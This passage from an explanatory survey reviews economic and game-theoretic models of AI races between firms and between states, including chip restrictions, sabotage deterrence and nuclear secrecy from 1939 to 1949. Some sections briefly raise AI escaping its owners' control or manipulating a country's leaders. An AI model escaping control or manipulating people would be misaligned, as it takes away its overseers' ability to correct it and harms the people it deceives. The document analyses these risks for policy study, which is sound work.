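Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less speed by keeping to the threshold. Making the technology less dangerous, however, can lead pacing firms to race. If the hazard of racing falls from 3% to 1% a year, they no longer have enough reason to hold back, so they race and face a 1% annual hazard where they had faced none.

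### What happens if rivals cannot see each other's progress

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a case in which each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed lag. Suppose both firms have promised to hold back, and each will race if it catches the other cheating. A firm that secretly speeds up has the whole lag to build a lead before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but can't recover the lost ground.

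The length of lag that pacing can survive depends on how dangerous racing is. With the numbers used above, the formulas give:

| Hazard of racing | Longest lag at which firms keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.1% a year | 4 months |
| 2.5% a year | 21 months |
| 3% a year | Almost 4 years |

Pacing fails below 2% however short the lag, but above 5% it can last with any lag. Between 2% and 5%, a lag of a few months matters only if the firms were close to racing anyway, though it would matter more if AI progress changed profits faster than in this example.

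In the 2013 model, openness can make teams less careful. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result, but only their firms can respond to what they learn, and the prospect of a response keeps each firm from cheating. Openness is therefore more useful where firms can still change course.

A firm can reveal how capable a model is without letting others use it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as those from the AI testing organisation METR, inside firms to track their internal progress. A firm could then keep a dangerous model from the public without leaving its rivals to guess what the model can do. Hiding the model's capabilities as well would do more to encourage a race.

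The model probably understates the problem of hidden progress. In it, an undeployed AI system earns nothing and endangers no one, but a real firm can use such a system for research and may lose control of it before release.

*Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) models two firms that can stop developing AI but can never restart. Development creates a danger that ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival had already done so. Beyond that point, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

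When a firm stops racing and its rival is slow to find out, the firm falls behind while the rival continues and the danger remains. Racing until disaster strikes can then be an equilibrium. Faster news rules out that equilibrium, but it also tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Whether firms stop also depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh examine a case in which both firms would be better off stopping at once, but each suspects that the other might be a fanatic who never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but with a moderate amount, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. In that middle range, a little more transparency does not always help. Faster detection can at first rule out an early stop, because firms lose less by waiting for proof, and an early stop becomes possible again only when detection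 is very fast.

### Separating the prize from the shared danger

The economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), distinguishes two reasons for firms to move too fast. First, they are competing for a prize, since the firm that arrives earlier is more likely to lead the market. Second, each firm ignores most of the danger it creates, because it does not count the losses to rivals whose businesses a disaster would also destroy.

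Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a firm's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5.

A firm accepts another month of delay if the reduction in danger is worth more to it than the month. If a group of firms sets one speed for all, one of them gets the prize in any case, so the only cost of waiting a month is later profits, which Gan puts at 0.25%. The group therefore waits as long as another month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

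A firm that acts alone also loses ground in the contest, which costs it 2.5% a month when three firms are level. Its total cost is 2.75%. But it counts only a third of the danger that its delay removes, so it waits only if the month reduces the total hazard by three times as much, about 8.3 percentage points. That is 33 times what the group requires. Gan's calculations give these results:

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
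|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost stops capability research. Progress continues only because computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a lot. In this model, even a rule that adds just a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points if everyone slowed down together.

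### Which of these numbers to trust

The top row of the table shows Gan's starting assumptions, not a prediction. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing firms use half their computing power for capability research, and sets the contest's sensitivity to speed to produce that share. The other rows are the results, which estimate what would happen if the incentives or the rules changed.

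Those rows depend heavily on how much people learn while they wait. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Half of this learning happens without computing power set aside for safety. If people learned nothing from safety research, delay would only expose them to dangerous models for longer, and even the common rule would not slow development.

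The finding that a common rule slows development and makes it safer holds under large changes to the other inputs. If the race takes 36 months instead of 18, the common rule lengthens it to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, a benefit of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

The prize's share of the problem is less certain. In the baseline, making the prize independent of speed removes 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If firms already count all the danger they create, the same change removes only 39% of that difference. The result depends on the order because the prize and the ignored danger multiply each other's effects. A firm that ignores two thirds of the danger gives every benefit of speed three times as much weight relative to the danger.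 The average of the two orders is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the average is only 44%, and ignoring the danger to others becomes the larger cause.

The baseline also no longer holds if the race lasts less than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%. In either case, no contest makes firms settle on using half their computing power for capability research. With the original contest and a race of 9 or 12 months, firms still race, using as much computing power for capability research as the model allows.

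### More firms, fewer firms and weaker firms

In Gan's model, a race between two firms takes about 28 months and has a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three firms it takes 18 months and the chance is 75%, and with four or five it takes about 15 months and the chance is 81%. Adding firms speeds up the race because each firm has another rival to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the total danger. In Loury's model, by contrast, each firm makes less effort as the number of firms grows.

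The 53% and 81% figures rest on the assumption that adding firms does not add danger if every firm's speed stays the same. If each firm instead adds its own fixed danger, firms may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which cover one to five firms.

Gan assumes that each new firm brings its own computing power, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that the industry's total resources are fixed. Both find that more firms make the race riskier. This agreement is useful because, after a merger or a ban, a firm's chips and staff may leave the industry, as in Gan's model, or go to its competitors, as in the other.

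Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win. A firm that warns about AI while building it may therefore be consistent, and may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest.

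Competition does not make every kind of AI less safe. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models everyday errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The company that uses the chatbot pays for these errors, and competition generally leads such companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The firm that supplies the AI model may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit. In a race to AGI, much of the harm falls on others, so the competing firms have less incentive to invest in safety.

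These results suggest that restrictions may reduce danger more by removing a competitor than by only delaying one. Suppose a restriction puts one of Gan's three firms a year ahead of the other two. That firm's chance of winning rises from 33% to 55%, but by the model's formula its gain in the contest from saving another month falls only from 2.5% to 2.1%, so it still has most of its reason to hurry.

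Even removing a rival does not always make the remaining firm careful. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's own progress raises its profit by the same percentage however far behind its rival is. If a ban froze the rival completely, the leader would pace only if the hazard exceeded (1 − *g*)α, or 5% in the example, while two evenly matched firms could pace together at a hazard of 2%. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm whose rival has made no progress has no more reason to continue than one in a close race, and often has less. In one example, where the firms share a market, a firm that already has most of it gains less by pulling further ahead. Whether a restriction makes the leader more careful therefore depends on how much it can still gain when it is far ahead.

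When few firms are competing, denying chips to a rival might delay its project but also make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but with few firms they may also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. The Harris School article therefore describes limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain as a possible alternative to restricting everyone's resources.

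### Why one firm's restraint is not enough

Gan also estimates what happens if just one of three firms slows to the pace set by the common rule. The other two reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three follow the rule, it falls to 6%. One firm slowing down therefore achieves only 27% of the full reduction in risk, mostly because the other two are still creating danger.

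When one firm slows down, its rivals do not always do the same. In the baseline case, they do not react if the firm slows only slightly. If the prize were smaller relative to the value of the firms' other business, they would speed up.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to moving slowly and investing in safety leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan's result is compatible with this, but suggests that competitors may slow down too little for such commitments to replace a common rule.

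The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, calls for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each firm still gains as much by going faster. The audits could lead firms to do more safety work. If every firm raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Firms would offset part of the benefit by raising the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance would be 4% if firms made the same safety effort and followed a common rule on speed.

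Gan does not model how well the audits work or what rivals might learn from them. The accord does not require firms to publish the results. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that voluntary pacing might become easier if it did and the results revealed internal capabilities.

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to pace would not hold, even if every firm made it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, such a promise can hold without a government. The main difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that breaks its word, while Gan's firms choose a research share once and cannot respond. Real firms can respond, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they hide much of their progress, and there are more than two of them.

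### Why sharing everything could slow the race

Gan finds that if all firms published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule even without a speed limit. No firm could then get ahead, so speed would not help it win the prize. Each firm's research would also advance every other firm.

Suppose one of three firms does a little more research. If it keeps its findings private, it gets the full benefit of reaching advanced AI sooner but counts only a third of the danger it adds. If it publishes them immediately, its work brings every firm's arrival forward by a third as much. The firm's benefit from speed is then reduced by the same factor as the danger it counts, so it weighs the two in the same proportion as the whole industry would, and slows down.

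Real open releases fall short of this. Firms usually publish after a delay, which gives them a head start, and keep some research private. Publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal how the firm trained it, so rivals may get a finished product without the means to make the next one. If American firms shared findings with each other, foreign rivals would get them too unless the firms found a way to prevent it. Gan's model does not include foreign rivals.

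The model covers the danger of losing control over AI, but not the danger of criminals or hostile states using what firms publish. A finding that removes a reason to race could also help someone build a weapon, so the result is a weak argument for publishing everything. It does show a drawback of restricting access to findings. Being first is worth less if rivals can soon copy a discovery, so a restriction that stops them from copying it preserves the leader's reason to hurry.

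## When rival states race and when they hold back

Firms that agree to slow down can sign a contract and sue a partner that breaks it. States have no court above them that can enforce such a promise, so each has to watch the other and respond on its own. States also have to measure their military strength against their rivals', whereas a company can prosper while a rival grows faster. And unlike a company, a state that is losing a race can use force. The United States or China, for example, might attack the other's data centres.

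States have one more reason to be careful than the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, which count only their own lost profits. A government also has to consider the lives of its citizens. Game theorists disagree about whether fear of a disaster is enough to stop states from racing.

### A leader, a laggard and four outcomes

Roussel and colleagues model two states that are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Each state either pauses or races. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that hits both states, but if it paused there is no risk. The 15% figure is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. One of the states gets superintelligence in the end even if both pause, so a pause is not a ban.

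The states' choices depend on four numbers. The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead. Racing while the rival pauses gains a state 0.15 on the same scale, so a laggard that is 0.15 behind can draw level that way. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm from losing control is measured against the gain from winning, so a value of 2 means that a disaster would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.

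The last number is uncertainty, which Roussel and colleagues describe as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formulas one state always wins, and uncertainty works like luck in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

With a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, the formulas give these outcomes for different costs of losing control:

| Capability gap | Both race | Trust problem | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
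|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | – | – | Below 3.9 | Above 3.9 |

If the states are evenly matched, racing while its rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, which is worth the risk when the cost of a disaster is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in the assurance game described earlier, where each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, a state pauses even if its rival races. Pausing then lowers the chance of disaster only from 15% to 12%, but the state fears a disaster enough to accept a much lower chance of winning.

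As the gap grows, the two states' interests diverge. The leader will probably win without racing, so it has little reason to take risks, while the laggard will probably lose unless it races. At a gap of 0.3, the leader always pauses, and the laggard races alone unless it puts the cost at 3.9 or more.

Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or uncertainty is greater. For two evenly matched states, either reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 or doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 lowers the cost at which a joint pause becomes possible from 1.6 to about 0.8.

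Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite warnings from researchers, the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity. This is weak evidence that a joint pause is near. Much of it comes from the United States, but a joint pause requires both rivals to fear losing control. A government can also fund a safety institute and keep racing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that elections every four years may lead American governments to favor short-term gains.

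### How a wider gap can prevent a joint pause

Suppose two evenly matched states both rate the harm from losing control at 2. They can pause together if each trusts the other to do so. If one denies the other chips and takes a lead of 0.1, the state that is behind will race whatever the leader does. The leader then races too, and the chance of disaster is 15%.

If the ban instead opens a gap of 0.2, the leader is secure enough to pause and only the laggard races. The laggard wins 38% of the time, so the chance of disaster is about 6%. With a gap of 0.3, the chance of disaster is about 3%. A modest restriction can therefore rule out a joint pause without making the leader secure enough to pause alone, while a severe one leaves only the laggard racing, which is safer than both sides racing.

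If both states put the harm at 5, opening any of these gaps leads both to pause. Denying access then solves the trust problem, because the leader no longer needs to race and the laggard is too afraid to race alone.

Hostility also matters, because Roussel and colleagues count it as part of the winner's advantage. If the cost is 2 and the winner's advantage is 0.7, evenly matched states have a trust problem, and they still have one after a ban opens a gap of 0.1 between them. But if the ban also makes losing so frightening that the winner's advantage rises to 1, both states race.

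Nobody has measured the gap between the United States and China on this scale. But the United States leads by several months, and if it paused for longer than that while China raced, China would probably catch up. That suggests a gap below 0.15. In that range, a joint pause is still possible at moderate costs, but a slightly wider gap could rule it out.

### Two games from RAND

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two equal countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets a benefit, *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*, from using its rival's AI. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*.

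If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing one that accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. Accelerating against a careful rival is therefore worth an extra

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If the extra value a state gets from accelerating is more than the shared loss *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both states accelerate. If it is less, they can either both accelerate or both develop carefully. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, accelerating is worth an extra 2, so mutual restraint is possible only if *c* is greater than 2.

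In the model by Abraham and colleagues, as in the simple two-player game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate always does the same, because its own restraint cannot reduce the shared loss. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter, so restraint by one side helps, and a state that is frightened enough will pause even if its rival does not. That assumption fits a disaster caused by the first finished superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues' assumption fits better if the danger is a war or the misuse of AI, which one side's caution might not prevent.

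Abraham and colleagues do not model access restrictions, but their formula suggests that restrictions have two opposite effects. Suppose the shared loss is 2.2, so that restraint is possible in the example. If each country now expects the winner to shut the loser out of its AI, *B* falls from 2 to 0. Accelerating is then worth 2.5, and restraint is no longer possible. But a country short of chips may gain little by accelerating. If it could raise its chance of being first only from 50% to 65%, accelerating would be worth 1.5, and it would again prefer restraint against a careful rival. The country that imposed the restriction, however, still has its chips and may still want to accelerate.

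In a second version, AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries earn money from weaker AI in the meantime. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared loss by 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint would therefore become harder to sustain as AGI came closer. Restraint can survive even when accelerating alone earns more in the short run if countries can see and punish each other's choices, AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and joint restraint earns more than joint acceleration.

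The second RAND model, from Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), gives states a more hostile option, sabotage. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, whereas repetition can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. In both RAND models, states need a large shared danger to escape a prisoner's dilemma, at least when they play only once.

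### Why states might race towards ruin

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so gets nearly all the benefit. Each state deploys once being first is better than being second. The size of the catastrophe from an unsafe AGI doesn't affect that comparison, because both states suffer it equally whoever deploys first.

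For example, suppose AGI is worth 5, costs 1 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each state 20. The state that deploys first has an expected payoff of 4 − 4 − 1 = −1. The other gets none of the benefit but faces the same danger, so its expected payoff is −4. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, even at a loss. If the catastrophe cost 40, the payoffs would be −5 and −8, and deploying first would still be better by 3. Tan calls the range of values where states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

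This result depends on comparing only being first with being second. If neither state deploys, both get 0, which is better than −1. A state that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, which makes the example an assurance game. Tan acknowledges the difference, explaining that the model concerns a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other will keep going. Abraham and colleagues agree that a state with this expectation will race. The two models differ mainly in whether states can still change each other's expectations, and less in how danger affects states' choices.

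In Tan's model, fear of a catastrophe can speed up the race if each state trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20, being first is worth an extra 2 just because it keeps the rival from deploying. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the state would rather be first even if its AGI were worthless. A worse catastrophe would give it a stronger reason to hurry.

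Tan suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits. In the example, a 44% share would make both states wait until the expected benefits were large enough to justify the danger to both. Tan also suggests fining whoever deploys an unsafe system, but no authority could collect such a fine from the United States or China.

The model has mixed implications for access restrictions. If the leader can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy AGI for a long time, it has time to be careful, so a ban that achieved this would make the race safer. But a laggard that sees its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system to avoid total defeat. A ban gives it more reason to do so if it leaves the laggard close behind and denies it the benefits of AI.

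### Whether the race is a problem of trust

Supporters of racing argue that the first state to get superintelligence could dominate all others, so the United States cannot risk letting China win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this premise for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that states are well informed and want above all to survive. It argues that these assumptions make racing too dangerous.

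If superintelligence could overcome a country's nuclear deterrent, that country would have good reason to attack a rival's project before it succeeded. The state building superintelligence could avoid this danger only if its rival did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. Such a large project would be very hard to keep secret, and a rival that thought it could win might be right.

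Katzke and Futerman add that any AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Such an AI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, since otherwise rivals could catch up. Fast growth would also make it especially hard to control. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

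These dangers would affect even a state that raced alone, so they reduce the benefit of breaking an agreement. If they are large enough, each state prefers joint restraint to racing alone, and the problem is whether each can trust the other to hold back. But Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a state is to lose control of its AI. A government that thought this very unlikely, and did not expect its rival to attack, could accept their reasoning and still see a prisoner's dilemma. The danger to democracy also does not deter a ruler who would personally hold the new power.

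Even states that wanted to hold back would need to check that their rivals were doing the same. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the economy. If they are right, Vaynman and Volpe's objection that civilian and military AI are too alike to inspect separately would matter less. But that objection applies more to superintelligence as ordinary commercial models become stronger. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage proposes checking how countries use their computing power, so that little of it is unaccounted for. This could reveal a very large hidden project without requiring inspectors to judge the purpose of every model.

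*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar case against racing and adds that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. If that is right, an American rush to get there could prompt China to race too. If it is wrong, American restraint would be risky, because in the models by Tan and by Abraham and colleagues, a state does badly if it holds back while its rival races.

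### Whether winning would be decisive

The case for racing is weaker if the winner could not dominate the loser. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the benefits of winning the race may be smaller than supporters claim, and that racing is in no country's interest.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chance of disarming a nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could make the task harder with decoys. If missile defences became perfect, the defender could smuggle nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities.

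Fearon points out that North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. By the same logic, rapid economic growth from AGI would not allow either the United States or China to conquer the other. New weapons would also take time to design, build and introduce, giving the other side a chance to respond.

The argument is strongest for the survival of nuclear powers. It is weaker for countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon also sets aside the possibility that AI could manipulate people so effectively that a country's leaders or officers would no longer resist. He considers this fanciful, but thinks little could protect a country against it.

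An advantage might not last long, either. Brundage, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warned in 2025 that leading AI companies could not stop skilled government hackers from stealing their models, so other states would not be far behind. This weakens the case for trying to win whatever the risks. Restrictions on chips or model use may also fail if developers cannot protect the weights.

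If winning is less than decisive, restraint is easier in all these models, and setting back a rival's AI is worth less. But governments act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If leaders on both sides believe this, they may race or attack even if Fearon is right.

### Deterring a race with threats of sabotage

In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed using this fear to discourage states from rushing to build superintelligence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* explains that a state that saw its rival nearing superintelligence could threaten to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks on data centres. If every state expected this, perhaps none would try to build superintelligence alone. The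 proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), recalls the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates a prediction from a recommendation. The prediction is that if an American superintelligence would leave China powerless, China will sabotage it, and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that both countries slowly develop AI together under the threat of sabotage. The prediction could be true even if the recommendation were bad. Supporters of the recommendation can reply to critics that states will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to make their threats predictable.

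In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. One could reply that sabotage need not mean war, because a cyberattack can be limited and hard to trace. Katzke and Futerman agree that an attacker might expect to contain a limited strike, but they think this makes an attack more likely, and the attacker could be wrong about how the target would respond.

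It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after it is attacked, but sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes its AI. Since outsiders cannot easily tell how close a project is to completion, they may strike too late or attack a project that was never a threat. Brundage suggests threatening force only as a last resort against states that break agreed safety standards. That would make the trigger clearer, but states would first have to agree on the standards and on how to check compliance.

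Sabotage might also fail. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists ways to protect an AI project, including hiding data centres, hardening them against attack and building spare ones. These defences are expensive and may slow development, but they would weaken the threat that MAIM depends on. A rival might also attack before the defences were ready. In Root's model, the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the race less stable, which is another reason to doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace.

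*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, without depending on winning the race or slowing it. The strategy includes making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. A country that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to race or to attack first.

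Denying a country access may make it more likely to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a well-informed rival's belief that it can still win is one of the few things that might keep it from attacking. A severe chip ban could destroy that belief. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. But if restrictions kept China from either catching up or copying, and its leaders thought an American victory would leave them powerless, they might see sabotage as the only way to avoid defeat.

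## Nuclear secrecy and the American monopoly, 1939 to 1949

The models of racing states assume that a leader can hold a rival back, but they cannot show how well this works in practice. The early history of the atomic bomb offers some evidence. Between 1939 and 1949, physicists and then the US government tried to keep research findings, bomb designs and uranium from Germany, the Soviet Union and even Britain.

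### Physicists try to keep fission secret

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons. If each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction could release enormous energy. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested in 1935 that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists found the idea alien to science.

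By 1939 Szilard was in New York. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, France's leading nuclear physicist, that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission released neutrons. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

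Physicists at Columbia had found the same thing and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a rival American group promised to cooperate.

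Joliot refused. He believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away and expected copies of the papers to reach Germany anyway. His team also wanted to be first so it could raise money for nuclear power. The French did not trust everyone to keep a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. A press report had also given them the impression that Americans were already publishing the important results. Part of the problem was therefore a lack of trust, as in an assurance game.

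A single refusal ended the plan. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support uranium research.

After the war began, American physicists tried again, without government involvement, to limit publication of fission research. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and in the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates, so their authors would not lose credit.

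### Whether secrecy misled German physicists

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, is much easier to obtain than heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a low figure, 3.0 millibarns, which suggested that graphite would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to.

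In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got a figure of 7.5 and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans turned to heavy water but never had enough. Weart therefore suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a different explanation. Bothe used the purest graphite that German industry made in quantity, but it contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than the graphite in Fermi's experiments. Another German physicist detected the boron a few months later. In February 1942 a German army review acknowledged the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany was also short of coke, the raw material for graphite, because it needed coke to make steel.

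If this is right, secrecy about graphite delayed the German project little, if at all. Bothe might have learned from Fermi's figure that the fault lay in his sample, but that would not have given Germany purer coke. The German physicist Werner Heisenberg had in any case predicted the same figure of 3.0 in 1939. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite before they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. Germany's best graphite maker had used American coke until imports stopped in January 1940, and losing that supply may have hurt the German project more than not having Fermi's figure.

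Physicists also withheld a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton, who had worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would undergo fission. This was a valuable clue to making a bomb, but it would have helped Germany little because Germany never built a working reactor.

### A race against a rival that had stalled

President Roosevelt authorised the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build a bomb, in December 1941. Two months later the German army decided that uranium research would not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian ministry. The German project cost roughly a thousandth as much as the American one. Yet scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, believed they were in a close race. Secrecy kept each side from learning how far ahead or behind it was.

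After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans were no longer racing it to build a bomb, but they did not slow down, and they tested one in July.

### What the United States published and whom it shut out

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report, which explained in general terms how the Manhattan Project had made the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, supported publication. He wanted to justify the project's cost and to draw a clear line between what people could and could not discuss. He also thought, wrongly, that the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union.

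The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of the Smyth Report in Russian. The first American edition had mentioned an unexpected problem with the reactors at Hanford, where the Americans made plutonium. General Leslie Groves removed the passage from the second edition, and the Soviets noticed the omission when they compared the two.

In 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets with other countries. This cut off Britain, which had paused its own project during the war and sent its experts to join the American one. Britain had restarted its project after Hiroshima, so the Act was not the only cause of the British bomb, but it ended any prospect of relying on joint work. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, and the United States resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958. The restriction delayed an ally at most, and may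 have strengthened Britain's wish for its own bomb.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

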